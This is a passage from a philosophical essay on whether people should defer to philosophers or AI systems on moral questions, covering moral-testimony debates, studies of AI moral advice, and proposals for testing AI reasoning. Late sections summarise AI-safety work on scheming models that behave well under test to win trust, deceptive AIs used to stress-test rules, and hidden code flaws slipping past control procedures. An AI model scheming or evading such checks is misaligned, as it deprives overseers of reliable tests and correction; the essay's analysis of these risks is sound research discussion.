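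Government commissions have less power than this. They publish reasoned arguments, which ministers weigh against pressure from lobbyists, religious organisations and voters. Dowding says that governments rarely follow the advice in full and sometimes do something else entirely. Governments also seem not to regard philosophers as indispensable members of these bodies. By law, the British committee that advises on animal experiments has 12 members, of whom eight must be doctors or vets and at least one a lawyer. None has to be a philosopher, though one usually serves. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another British body, had no philosopher on its board when Dowding wrote.

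Dowding's argument is about where these bodies get their authority, and he does not measure how individual ministers or committee members make up their minds. A minister with no time to read a report might simply believe its conclusion, and a doctor on a hospital committee might simply believe a philosopher's opinion. Both would be deferring, even if the institution did not require it.

Interviews with philosophers on such committees suggest that this is uncommon. In *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, the philosophers interviewed generally agreed that they were not in a position to tell the other members what was right or how to solve an ethical problem. One said that a professional ethicist cannot simply supply the solution, because many of the questions call for discussion and have no right or wrong answer. The interviewees were more willing to say that philosophers contribute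 certain skills, though they disagreed about whether a theologian, for example, might contribute the same ones.

Philosophers in general are more confident. In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They widely agreed that philosophers are better than others at analysing moral problems, and a smaller majority thought philosophers are also better at judging them.

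A layperson should read these results with Goldman's fourth kind of evidence, experts' interests and biases, in mind, since philosophers have an interest in the value of philosophical training. That interest makes the committee members' modesty more striking. They have the best opportunity of any philosophers to act as moral authorities, yet they mostly describe themselves as helping other people to think. Working with people who do not share their training may have taught them how little weight their verdicts carry, or they may think it improper to claim special authority in front of colleagues.

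### Moral advice from AI

People may treat a chatbot's moral opinions differently from a philosopher's. Psychologists have begun to study this, mostly by asking participants to rate advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations written by humans and by OpenAI's GPT-4. The participants weren't told which were which, and they rated GPT-4's more highly.

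The humans in that comparison were university undergraduates, so the result does not show how GPT-4 compares with an expert. The test also used only ten pairs of answers explaining why certain actions were wrong or acceptable. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to the model's writing style.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, had 900 people rate advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah and from OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same 50 dilemmas. The dilemmas came from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column in which Appiah answers readers' questions. On average, the raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but there was no significant difference on nuance. In a companion study, people also preferred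 a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, although the differences were small, according to The Decoder, in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

Before the paper had passed peer review, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that readers should take such findings with a grain of salt because the column's questions are so difficult. Nobody has an answer key for them, so raters who call advice "correct" mean that it seems correct to them. A high mark may therefore show only that the advice fits what raters already find reasonable, and Appiah might sometimes lose marks for telling them something they do not want to hear.

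Style also complicates the comparison, as it did in the earlier study. To reduce its influence, researchers in a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing before asking it about 20 of the column's dilemmas. Participants chosen for their knowledge and experience of ethical decision-making then compared its advice with Appiah's. Even when the styles are similar, people may prefer advice that is wrong.

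People tend to trust advice less when they know it comes from a machine. Myers and Everett (2025) found that people rated human moral advisers as more trustworthy than AI advisers even when both gave identical advice, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about AI. Participants expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning readier to harm one person for a greater total benefit, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. Children may have a similar preference. Schmittat and Burgmer cite an experiment in which children preferred moral advice from a person who could understand emotions over advice from an intellectually superior machine.

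These findings are compatible with those of Dillion and colleagues, since people can admire the text of a piece of moral advice and still be wary of its source. People also look for good character in human moral experts, and many doubt that a machine has a character at all. This wariness may fade as people get used to asking chatbots for advice. GPT-4 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, and ratings of newer models could be higher or lower.

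Rating advice highly is also not the same as deferring to it. Someone who reads two pieces of advice and marks one as more thoughtful has judged the reasons, as the lawyer in the opening section did. The ratings show that AI can write moral advice that people find persuasive, which is a premise of the argument against trusting it.

### The first step of the reply

If the experts in the reply's first step are moral philosophers and relying on them means deferring to them, there is little sign that people do what the step describes. This does not refute the step, which is a claim about what people do *rightly*. People may be failing to defer to philosophers when they should, just as many patients ignore their doctors' good advice to exercise. But much of the reply's appeal comes from the idea that a person reluctant to trust AI already trusts experts in the same way. She does trust her doctor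 that way, but probably not philosophers, so anyone who wants her to defer to an AI about population ethics is asking her to begin a new practice and should give her a reason for it.

A defender of the reply could cite religion as an older example of deference on questions that humans cannot check. Participants named religious figures far more often than philosophers, and many believers accept moral teachings on the authority of a priest or a scripture. However, religious authorities contradict one another on many such questions, so many believers must be deferring to somebody who is mistaken. Religion therefore shows that people can defer in this way, but not that they choose the right authority.

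People do rely on moral advisers in the weaker sense of taking their opinions into account. Readers write to columnists, and governments put philosophers on commissions, presumably because they expect the advice to improve their decisions. That practice supports consulting an AI as one more adviser, but it doesn't support Bentham's Bulldog's proposal to hand such questions over to AI.

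## Whether anyone should defer to a philosopher

People seldom defer to philosophers, but perhaps they should. Philosophers have debated this mainly as a question about moral testimony. Pessimists think there is something wrong with holding a moral belief on another person's word, even a trustworthy person's. Optimists think this is no worse than relying on testimony about medicine or history. Pessimists disagree about what is wrong with it, and their explanations have very different implications for AI.

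Much of the debate concerns an example from the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows is reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

### Moral understanding

Hills introduced Eleanor in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Hills accepts that Eleanor could learn from her friend's word alone that eating meat is wrong, but objects that Eleanor does not understand why.

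Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats this kind of understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose eating meat is wrong because farming makes animals suffer for the sake of a minor pleasure. Someone who understands this can follow the explanation and give it in her own words. She can infer the wrongness from the suffering and cite the suffering when asked why eating meat is wrong. She can also do these things in similar cases, such as wearing fur. Eleanor cannot say whether her friend's verdict extends to fur, or to oysters, which may feel nothing. Her friend could tell her each answer, but Hills thinks the abilities come from practice, as swimming does.

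Moral understanding helps people judge new situations correctly. Hills also thinks people need it to act for the right reasons. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but in her view his action lacks moral worth because he is not responding to what makes it right.

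None of this implies that Eleanor would have done better to ignore her friend. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but points out that this makes relying on it less than ideal rather than bad. Hills similarly concedes that people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Hills compares them to someone who cannot stop at one glass of wine, and so should not try to drink just one as a temperate person would.

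In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022), the philosopher Iskra Fileva doubts that Eleanor's lack of understanding explains the unease about her. Most people think it wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers have struggled to explain the difference, yet Fileva observes that few of them think it improper to rely on these intuitions in the meantime. She concludes that people object to relying on *someone else's* understanding or feelings, not to a lack of understanding as such. She traces the objection to a commitment to governing moral life collectively, with each person playing a part.

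Another possibility is that the fault lies in never going on to think about the question. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, imagines learning from someone else that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong. He could hardly be criticised for believing this at first. But if he still believed it 20 years later only because that person had said so, he would have failed to take ownership of his moral beliefs. Relying on the same person all that time for facts about the foxes' mating habits would involve no such failure.

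### Whether philosophy aims at truth

Hills's argument does not dispute the authority of a good moral judge, but Keith Allen, a philosopher at York, questions whether philosophers have that kind of authority. His *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony?* (2019) contrasts a physicist who says that black holes exist with a distinguished philosopher who says that free will is compatible with determinism. It seems reasonable to believe the physicist, but odd to believe the philosopher without hearing the argument. Allen does not object to taking a philosopher's word about who holds which theory, only to taking it on claims that require philosophical assessment, such as whether a theory is true or an argument compelling.

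Allen's explanation begins with what he calls "intransigent" disagreement, in which people keep their views when others argue against them and nobody considers them irrational for it. A philosopher may spend a career rejecting a colleague's theory while recommending the colleague's articles for publication. He thinks such disputes partly reflect differences in sensibility. Philosophers judge theories by their simplicity, fit with science and fidelity to common sense, but do not agree on how to weigh these against one another. Taste also plays a part, as when W. V. Quine rejected a theory that admitted merely possible objects partly because it offended those with "a taste for desert landscapes".

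Allen tentatively concludes that philosophy may aim to make sense of how things hang together rather than to find the truth, and that people with different sensibilities may do this in different ways. If so, he suggests, perhaps we should accept or entertain a philosophical theory without believing it. A layperson who took a theory on a philosopher's word would miss the appreciation of reasons that gives philosophy its point, and she might not share the philosopher's reasons if she knew them.

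Philosophers' intransigence is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. They may tolerate one another's views because the questions are hard and the evidence is balanced, which would also explain why they keep arguing as though someone could be right. Allen himself mentions Catherine Elgin's suggestion that a community may benefit from letting rival theories develop, because this may eventually lead to agreement. He also limits his claim to contemporary English-speaking analytic philosophy.

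*The testimony challenge against the possibility of philosophical knowledge* (2024) argues that philosophical testimony fails to meet the conditions under which evidence can justify a belief. This argument does not depend on the idea that philosophy has some other aim. Testimony in science and mathematics can take the place of people's own reasons, but the paper denies that philosophical testimony can. It concludes that anyone whose only evidence for a philosophical belief is testimony has no justification for it. If so, Eleanor would lack justification as well as understanding.

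Ranalli (2020), in *The puzzle of philosophical testimony*, explains why neither side can easily dismiss the other. In the paper's example, an epistemologist tells someone that knowledge is more than justified true belief. Simply believing the epistemologist seems intellectually wrong, yet it is hard to see why people may take an expert's word in other subjects but not in philosophy.

The claim that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge is a good example because it is easy to demonstrate. Someone glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. She has a justified true belief about the time, but most people would deny that she knows it. Anyone who has thought about this case for a minute no longer needs the epistemologist's word, which may be why relying on that word seems lazy. A belief based on it could still be justified, however, and few philosophical claims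 are so easy to understand.

Ranalli finds that pessimism about philosophical testimony lacks adequate support. He also considers whether philosophy has its own rules against believing on testimony, as teachers imply when they tell students to think for themselves. He argues that such rules are implausible, compatible with believing on testimony, or merely norms of the discipline that don't make such beliefs wrong. A patient deciding whether to refuse treatment has no obvious reason to follow the rules of a philosophy course.

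### The risk of doing wrong

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) makes the best-known case for optimism. He argues that people who are uncertain have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. Suppose a landlord is deciding whether to evict a tenant who fell behind with the rent during an illness. He has good reason to think that his own decisions in such cases are unfair three times in ten, and his sister's only once in ten. If he follows his own judgment instead of hers, he triples the risk of wronging the tenant. Enoch concludes that deferring to a better judge is sometimes admirable and sometimes morally required.

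Enoch agrees with the pessimists that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and attributes this to the emotions that go with moral judgment. The landlord ought to care about the tenant's illness and fear of losing her home, not just about avoiding whatever his sister calls wrong. Fileva replies that people often judge without the appropriate feelings, as when they judge a disaster in a distant country to be terrible, and nobody objects. In any case, Enoch's explanation does not weaken his argument, because the landlord's coldness would not justify evicting the tenant.

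Enoch's argument assumes that the landlord has good grounds for trusting his sister, which is plausible because she has no money at stake. Paulina Sliwa thinks similar cases are common. Her *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) describes a couple who wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They ask a friend because they know their own interests may mislead them. Thinking harder might only help them rationalise what they want. Sliwa compares them with a doctor who asks a colleague to read a friend's X-ray because her hope for good news could bias her own reading.

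Sliwa holds that moral testimony is no different from other testimony, and explains the cases that seem odd in another way. If someone has to phone a friend to learn whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, his ignorance is disturbing, but calling the friend is the best thing he could do. Sliwa thinks Eleanor's mistake is to rely on one friend about a controversial question, since another equally reliable friend might have told her the opposite. Likewise, someone who has bought a painting that may be a Monet cannot settle the matter by believing one expert when the experts are divided.

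This explanation means that Sliwa gives the reply from expertise much less support than she first appears to. She does not think that testimony is a reliable source of belief on controversial questions, and says that someone who became a consequentialist on the basis of testimony would not be justified. So although she is a leading optimist, she would not think a layperson justified in taking a philosopher's word about population ethics. Fileva suspects that Sliwa's position leaves little room for deference at all, because needing testimony on an uncontroversial moral question reveals a defect in the person asking, and testimony on a controversial one is unreliable. But the wedding case falls between the two, because the couple can reasonably be unsure what is fair and an impartial friend may be likely to know.

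### Eating meat on the word of ethicists

The philosophers Sarah McGrath and Eric Schwitzgebel have both used vegetarianism to test whether people should defer to ethicists. Suppose Ruth eats meat, has thought about it a little, and can offer one or two plausible defences of it. She then learns that most ethicists who have studied the matter think eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. In *Should You Defer to Ethical Experts?*, Schwitzgebel (2019) thinks most professional ethicists in the United States probably do hold this view. Philosophers as a whole are split almost evenly on eating meat in ordinary circumstances, but his claim is only about ethicists and factory-farmed meat.

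Part of what Ruth learns from the ethicists may be factual, since they may know more than she does about how farms keep pigs or about the evidence that fish feel pain. McGrath calls relying on someone who has more non-moral information "impure" deference, and even pessimists accept it. Ruth should ask how much of the disagreement would remain if she knew the same facts.

If some of it did remain, McGrath thinks Ruth would have a reason to doubt that the ethicists were experts. As Schwitzgebel summarises her defence of non-deference, great ethicists have often been horribly wrong. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. But in a 2011 paper that Sliwa quotes, McGrath also shows why moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, need to say more. If some of those facts are deep and not obvious, we would expect some people to be better at discovering them,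 and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Davia and Palmira's explanation, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that deferring to a supposed moral expert seems suspicious in the same way as deferring to an equal. If so, the problem is that the ethicists have no clear advantage over Ruth.

Schwitzgebel is tempted to tell Ruth to defer. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares philosophical reasoning to archery, where the archer wants to hit the target by her own skill, not with a coach guiding her hand. Schwitzgebel answers that this is right in a contest, but that a hunter who needs dinner should take any help she can get. He thinks ethics outside the classroom is more like hunting.

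Schwitzgebel also considers reasons other than McGrath's for Ruth to rely on her own judgment. Insight into moral questions may be valuable in itself, and the philosophical community may learn more if some people defend unpopular views. Proper moral motivation may also require a person's own insight. For example, an apology is worth less when a child who has bullied another apologises only because her mother told her to. Schwitzgebel doubts that any of these reasons is quite enough on its own. The last is particularly weak in Ruth's case. Sincerity is part of what makes an apology good, but whether Ruth reached her view herself makes no difference to how much a pig suffers in the confinement she pays for.

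Ruth can change her conduct without fully changing her mind. Suppose she thinks that eating factory-farmed meat, if it is wrong, is 20 times as bad as the burden of giving it up. Then the risk outweighs the burden if she thinks the chance that it is wrong is more than one in 20. Learning that most specialists think it is wrong could reasonably raise her estimate well above that, even after she allows that people who already care about animals may be more likely to become specialists. She would then have good reason to stop buying such meat while she thinks further. On Hills's account, her abstinence would gain moral worth once she understood the reasons for it.

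Like the nurse in the opening section, Ruth weighs an opinion without deferring to it. Her solution also depends on having a safe option, which she has because hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to refuse factory-farmed meat. In population ethics there is often no safe option. On totalism, a government's failure to bring about a larger population may be an enormous loss, while on a critical-level theory the extra lives may make the world worse. Someone who wants to minimise the risk of wrongdoing in such a case has to decide which theory to trust.

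### What each view implies for AI

Hills's objection applies in full to an AI that is always right, such as Google Morals, the app Robert Howell imagined. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2014) concedes that people who cannot learn a moral fact for themselves without substantial difficulty or sacrifice should perhaps almost always defer, because otherwise they are liable to do something impermissible. He still thinks it would have been better to gain the knowledge without deferring. A user who got every moral verdict from such an app might always act rightly but be unable to explain any of her choices.

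If lost understanding is the problem, users could ask the AI for explanations instead of verdicts. Hills does not object to advice that people assess for themselves, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can acquire understanding through a cooperative exchange with the person who testifies. But nobody can understand, in Hills's sense, why something is so if it is not so. An AI that argued well for a false view of digital minds could teach a user to explain that view, apply it to new cases and answer questions about it. The user would feel that she understood, and on a question that humans cannot check, she would have no way to find out that she did not.

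Knutzen's distinction between forming and sustaining a belief counts particularly against the hand-off that Bentham's Bulldog proposes. On Knutzen's view, taking an AI's word once and reflecting later would be a minor fault at most, but he finds full deference with no later reflection the most troubling. Fileva's account might support a similar worry about society as a whole, since people who let a machine settle their moral questions would no longer be governing their moral life together.

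A better source could entirely remove the objection to deference if the problem with philosophers is that they are unreliable, or that nobody knows which of them to trust. McGrath's examples are about the failings of particular human beings. If Davia and Palmira are right that deferring to a moral expert is suspicious because the expert is really an equal, the suspicion should disappear when the source is demonstrably superior. Sliwa's objection to Eleanor would also lapse if Eleanor could tell which side of the controversy was right. Enoch's argument would then go further and imply that people with good reason to think an AI judged better than they did would often have a duty to defer to it. Without such a reason, Eleanor is no better off asking a chatbot than asking her friend.

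If Allen's suggestion about philosophy is correct, no source could be reliable in the required sense, because philosophical theories would not be competing to be true. An AI might still be better than any philosopher at constructing coherent accounts of the world. It might also learn a user's sensibility well enough to offer reasons that she would share, which would answer one of Allen's two worries about testimony, but it could not do the appreciating for her. The 2024 paper's argument would also be hard for an AI to escape if the obstacle it identifies lies in philosophy and not in the shortcomings of human philosophers.

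The case for waiting until one understands is weaker for governments than for individuals. A legislature may have to decide this year whether companies can delete AI systems that might be digital minds, and leaving the law as it is would also be a decision. Hills values understanding largely for its connection to virtue and moral worth, but a minister who sacrificed other people's interests to develop her own moral insight would have her priorities wrong. Knutzen allows deference when a decision is urgent, though he expects people to examine the matter afterwards. A government could do this by giving the law an expiry date and requiring a fresh debate before renewing it. But urgency does not make a source more reliable, so if the minister has no evidence that an AI judges these questions better than her ethics commission does, a deadline gives her no reason to prefer the AI's answer.

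## Whether a good record on checkable questions carries over

A middle view between trusting an AI's moral verdicts outright and never trusting them holds that a minister has no reason yet to prefer an AI's answer to her ethics commission's, but that developers could give her a reason by putting AI systems through tests no human philosopher has taken. Developers could score an AI on thousands of forecasts, which universities do not do before appointing philosophers. They could also make ten copies of the AI, change how much each copy relies on its intuitions, and see which one gets the most answers right, which nobody can do with a philosopher. These tests would have to use checkable questions, so the middle view depends on whether success on those questions is evidence of success on uncheckable ones.

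Philosophers already make a similar argument about science. *Trumping Naturalism Revisited* (Paseau 2024) examines the view that people should accept science's answer to a question whenever that answer is confident and unambiguous. The main argument for this view, the Track Record Argument, is that science has a better record than philosophy and other non-scientific inquiry where they conflict. But that argument supports believing science only on questions that science answers. The middle view goes further, using a record on scientific and other checkable questions as a reason to trust answers about ethics, which science does not answer.

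### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman described a plan for such tests in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. It builds on constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed for training a chatbot on written principles, such as that it should not lie. An AI model can judge which of two answers fits a principle better, so people do not have to judge every answer themselves. Shulman would use rules of good reasoning as the principles, in roughly these steps:

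1. Write down candidate rules. One might tell the system to ask whether it would judge the evidence the same way if the other political side stood to gain. Another might tell it to state its hypothesis before looking at the data.
2. Measure how each rule affects the accuracy of AI systems on questions with knowable answers.
3. Keep a small, simple set of the rules that help. An enormous rulebook could cheat by listing the right answer for every situation.
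4. Train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until liars fail and truthful systems succeed.
5. Apply the rules to harder questions, including philosophical ones.

There is some evidence that simple rules can make reasoning more reliable. Shulman says perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals offer Registered Reports, in which they agree to publish a study before anyone knows its results, and he says these studies hold up about as often as they should. He adds that the benefit could shrink if every journal adopted the practice and some researchers began inventing data. The evidence for the fourth step is thinner. Shulman cites an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 write programs containing hidden flaws and tested procedures for keeping the flaws out. The procedures helped, but some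 flaws still got through.

Shulman would also test whether the rules work on very hard questions before anyone relied on them for those. For example, developers could give an AI only the data available in 1900 and see whether it could predict quantum mechanics. Success would be evidence that good reasoning carries over from easy questions to hard ones. But there can be few such tests, because there has been only one history. If developers adjust an AI after seeing how it did on quantum mechanics, they have given it hints about nuclear weapons, so predicting those is no longer a fair test. Physicists also eventually confirmed quantum mechanics by experiment. Predicting it would therefore show that an AI reasons well when evidence is scarce, but not necessarily when decisive evidence will never arrive.

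In Bentham's Bulldog's version, the AIs are superintelligent and each has its own "epistemic constitution", or broad approach to reasoning. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another prefers general principles and simple theories. People find out which constitution does best in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then ask the AIs that use it the philosophical questions and trust their answers. Trusting the answers requires a stronger claim than Shulman made. He expected that extending tested rules to hard topics would be better than the way people handle them now, "probably quite dramatically so", but an adviser could be dramatically better than people at philosophy and still be wrong about population ethics.

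### Equal records and different moral starting points

Suppose two AI systems, Alder and Birch, have forecast the same 1,000 events and done equally well. When either gave an event a 70% chance, it happened about 70% of the time. A government asks both systems whether to adopt a policy that would eventually give the world 20 billion people instead of 10 billion. They agree on every forecast about the policy, including that average welfare would be 60 with 10 billion people and 35 with 20 billion, on a scale where 0 is a life no better than no life.

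Alder starts from totalism, so it multiplies the number of people by their average welfare. The smaller population scores 10 × 60 = 600 and the larger scores 20 × 35 = 700, so Alder recommends the policy. Birch starts from a critical-level theory and counts only welfare above a threshold of 20. The smaller population then scores 10 × 40 = 400 and the larger scores 20 × 15 = 300, so Birch recommends against the policy.

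The government cannot use the forecasting records to choose between them, because neither system's moral starting point affected any of its forecasts. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Alder would have had the same record whether or not totalism is true, so the ratio is 1 and the record is no evidence for totalism. A bad record would still have given the government reason to doubt Birch's estimates of future welfare, and perhaps the care with which Birch reasons about anything.

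A real tournament had a similar result. In 2022, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to discuss and forecast long-term dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

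The tournament may not have been a sensitive test of skill. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about slow trends, and simple methods such as assuming a trend would continue did well on them. But extinction is a matter of fact, and forecasting the next three years looks much closer to forecasting extinction than to judging population ethics. If a good forecasting record gives little guidance about which view of extinction to adopt, it is unlikely to help much with the choice between Alder and Birch.

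Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue more generally that good performance gives very little guidance about how to reason. They think people also need principles that are not justified by results, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. Occam's razor also illustrates how transfer might go wrong. Suppose the constitution that wins in physics puts great weight on simplicity, because simple physical theories have predicted well. In ethics it would probably favour totalism over a theory with an extra threshold, and either of them over a long list of separate duties. But nobody has found out whether simple moral theories are more often true. Bentham's Bulldog grants that reasoning on checkable questions may mostly be a search for simple theories that fit the data, and that reaching the right moral view may require starting with the right intuitions.

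He has a partial answer about intuitions. Humans often misjudge large problems because they cannot picture the numbers involved, and he expects that superintelligent systems would not have biases of this kind. If Birch adopted its threshold only because it failed to grasp how much good 10 billion extra lives could contain, a less biased system would drop the threshold. Researchers could test for this bias on checkable questions about quantities. However, many defenders of critical-level theories understand the numbers and still think that adding lives of low welfare does not improve the world, so removing biases would not obviously change their minds.

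Developers could also include philosophical questions on which nearly everyone is confident, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. This would rule out some terrible advisers, but Alder and Birch would both pass. It would also penalize correct answers wherever nearly everyone is confident and wrong. Examiners in Aristotle's Athens, for example, might have marked an AI down for condemning slavery.

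The case for transfer is stronger for the parts of moral disputes that rest on logic or fact. Shulman's historical examples are mostly of this kind. Defenders of the divine right of kings, some of them scholars living on royal money, claimed that God had given monarchs a mandate. Opponents of letting women into a profession argued that women did not want to enter it, which, as Shulman says, would have made the ban pointless. An AI that was good at finding contradictions and false factual claims could have exposed both arguments without any special moral insight. Shulman declined a request to name a present-day controversy that AI might resolve in the same way, because any example would offend some people.

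Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives another reason for some optimism. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks much of philosophy may be an extension of clear reasoning, logic, consistency with the evidence, and habits, such as a preference for simplicity, that have worked in fields with more objective answers. If so, an AI that excels in those fields has already learned much of what a philosopher needs. Bentham's Bulldog judges that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates, though not as well as doctoral students. But these models were trained on a great deal of philosophy, so their performance does not show that skill in mathematics or programming carries over to ethics.

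### Philosophers who grade AIs that grade their successors

In Bentham's Bulldog's other plan, philosophers grade AIs and the improved AIs grade their successors. This relies on people recognising better philosophy than they can produce, rather than on checkable questions. He says, for example, that it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level.

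Under Bentham's Bulldog's proposal, each generation of AI systems would surpass its graders by as much as they could still competently judge. The graders would mostly ignore whether they agreed with a system's conclusions, but they would count a conclusion as bad as "the Earth is flat" against it. Several different AIs would do the grading, to see whether their results agreed.

The assumption that people can recognise better work than they can produce is plausible in many fields. Someone who could never have found a mathematical proof may be able to follow it, and Carlsmith also wants developers to use the gap between producing good philosophy and evaluating it. But following a proof shows that the theorem is true, while recognising Parfit's brilliance does not show that his conclusions are true, and many philosophers who admire him reject some of his best-known claims. If a grader can recognise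 skill but not truth, each generation may be more skilful than the last without getting closer to the right answer.

Mistakes could also build up over generations. Suppose each generation has a 90% chance of making its successor a better philosopher and not just better at impressing it. If no later generation can undo a mistake, the chance that ten generations in a row will go well is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance could be much higher if later generations catch earlier errors, but they would need some way of noticing them. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that graders might eventually be unable to recognise philosophy better than their own. He would find it a little surprising if that ability stopped abruptly, because graders seem to have it in philosophy as well as in other fields.

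Wei Dai doubts that even the human graders are good enough. He has written that humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often cannot recognise good philosophy, citing how professional philosophers respond to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected her to take only the closed box, or nothing if it expected her to take both.

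"Two-boxers" say she should take both, because the money is already in place and taking both gets her $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. "One-boxers" point out that people who take only the closed box almost always leave with $1 million, while people who take both almost always leave with $1,000. More philosophers favoured two boxes than one in the PhilPapers Survey, and Dai thinks the two-boxers are mistaken.

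His example counts against philosophers only if one-boxing is right. A two-boxer would say that the survey shows philosophers recognising a good argument. No experiment would prove her wrong, because both sides already agree about who would leave with more money and disagree about whether that makes the choice rational. But Newcomb's problem still causes trouble for the plan. Whichever answer is correct, many professional philosophers give the wrong one after years of debate. If they cannot tell which of the existing arguments is correct, there is little reason to expect them to recognise the correct argument if an AI produced it.

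Dai also worries that an AI might learn to do good philosophy from human writing, then lose the ability when developers train it to give answers that users like. Even if it kept the ability, users might not know how to bring it out, for instance because they would not know which philosophers to ask it to imitate. Developers might also discover only after building a powerful system that it was worse at philosophy than at everything else, and by then their investors would be reluctant to hold it back. These worries are a reason to test philosophical ability early, before anyone depends on the system, even if the tests are imperfect.

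### What Greenblatt would require

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks what it would take to defer to AIs on work that is very hard to check. The hand-off he considers is narrower than the one Bentham's Bulldog proposes. Greenblatt uses "deference" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building safe successors, managing the dangers of advanced AI, and making the strategic decisions along the way. He wants humans to keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. But he expects the AIs to encounter philosophical questions while doing the delegated work, including questions about decision theory and how far they may go in persuading a government.

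Greenblatt thinks that the AIs would need to meet several conditions:

- They must not be scheming, which means secretly working against people while appearing to cooperate.
- They must faithfully pursue people's interests on large, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can effectively check.
- They must have good judgment where feedback is poor or absent, including on messy conceptual and philosophical work.
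- They must keep all of this up through work that would take humans decades, and still accept correction and shutdown.

He suggests the ability and judgment of the best human experts as a reasonable target, but says nobody really knows what would be enough.

Several of his proposed tests are meant to measure transfer directly. Developers could keep the results of a thoroughly explored field, such as string theory, out of an AI's training data and see whether it makes sensible progress from scratch. They could ask it to reproduce organisations' unpublished conceptual research. They could also train several versions of a system under supervision of varying quality and see how much worse each version behaves on tasks that its trainers could not check. A steady pattern would help them estimate how a system would behave on tasks that no one can check.

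An approach to reasoning is easier to test in an AI than in human experts. People who follow an approach have seldom left a long list of predictions, so there may be no record to judge it by. An AI could apply the approach to hundreds of past situations, knowing only what people knew at the time, and researchers could count how often its predictions were right.

Greenblatt assumes that developers have ruled out scheming by other means, because a schemer would behave well on tests to win trust. Shulman similarly says that his method works if developers have solved other problems of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Without these assumptions, a good record on checkable questions would be weak evidence even of honesty, since a dishonest system also has reason to answer those questions correctly.

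Philosophy is a problem for the tests even if scheming is not a concern. Greenblatt says that in such fields people cannot get a highly accurate answer just by spending more effort. Developers who keep adjusting an AI to satisfy human judges may therefore end up with one that approximates human judgment, including its mistakes. He thinks studies of how behaviour carries over should give at least some indication of whether this has happened. But in philosophy, researchers would have no known truths to compare the AI's answers with, only better human judgments.

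Greenblatt hopes that the first AIs, if they were good enough, could work on making their successors wiser and more trustworthy, so that each generation would be safer to rely on. He is fairly confident that something like this is possible but unsure how good the first systems would have to be. Such a process can correct flaws that the AIs recognise, but Birch would not regard its threshold as a flaw, so its successors might be better at everything else and still recommend against the policy.

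He would much prefer to buy more time for safety work before deferring at all. His argument for full deference applies mainly to an emergency in which developers cannot slow down and every alternative looks worse. It therefore gives little support to someone who could wait, such as a user curious about population ethics.

### Trusting experts beyond what anyone has tested

Carlsmith explains why ethics is harder to test than other subjects in which evidence is scarce. Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 today, but researchers can grade shorter-term or older forecasts and learn which methods tend to work. In philosophy, and especially in ethics, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". Researchers can observe that moral opinion has converged on some question, but that doesn't show that the consensus is right. A test of moral judgment therefore has to use either a different subject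 or human opinion.

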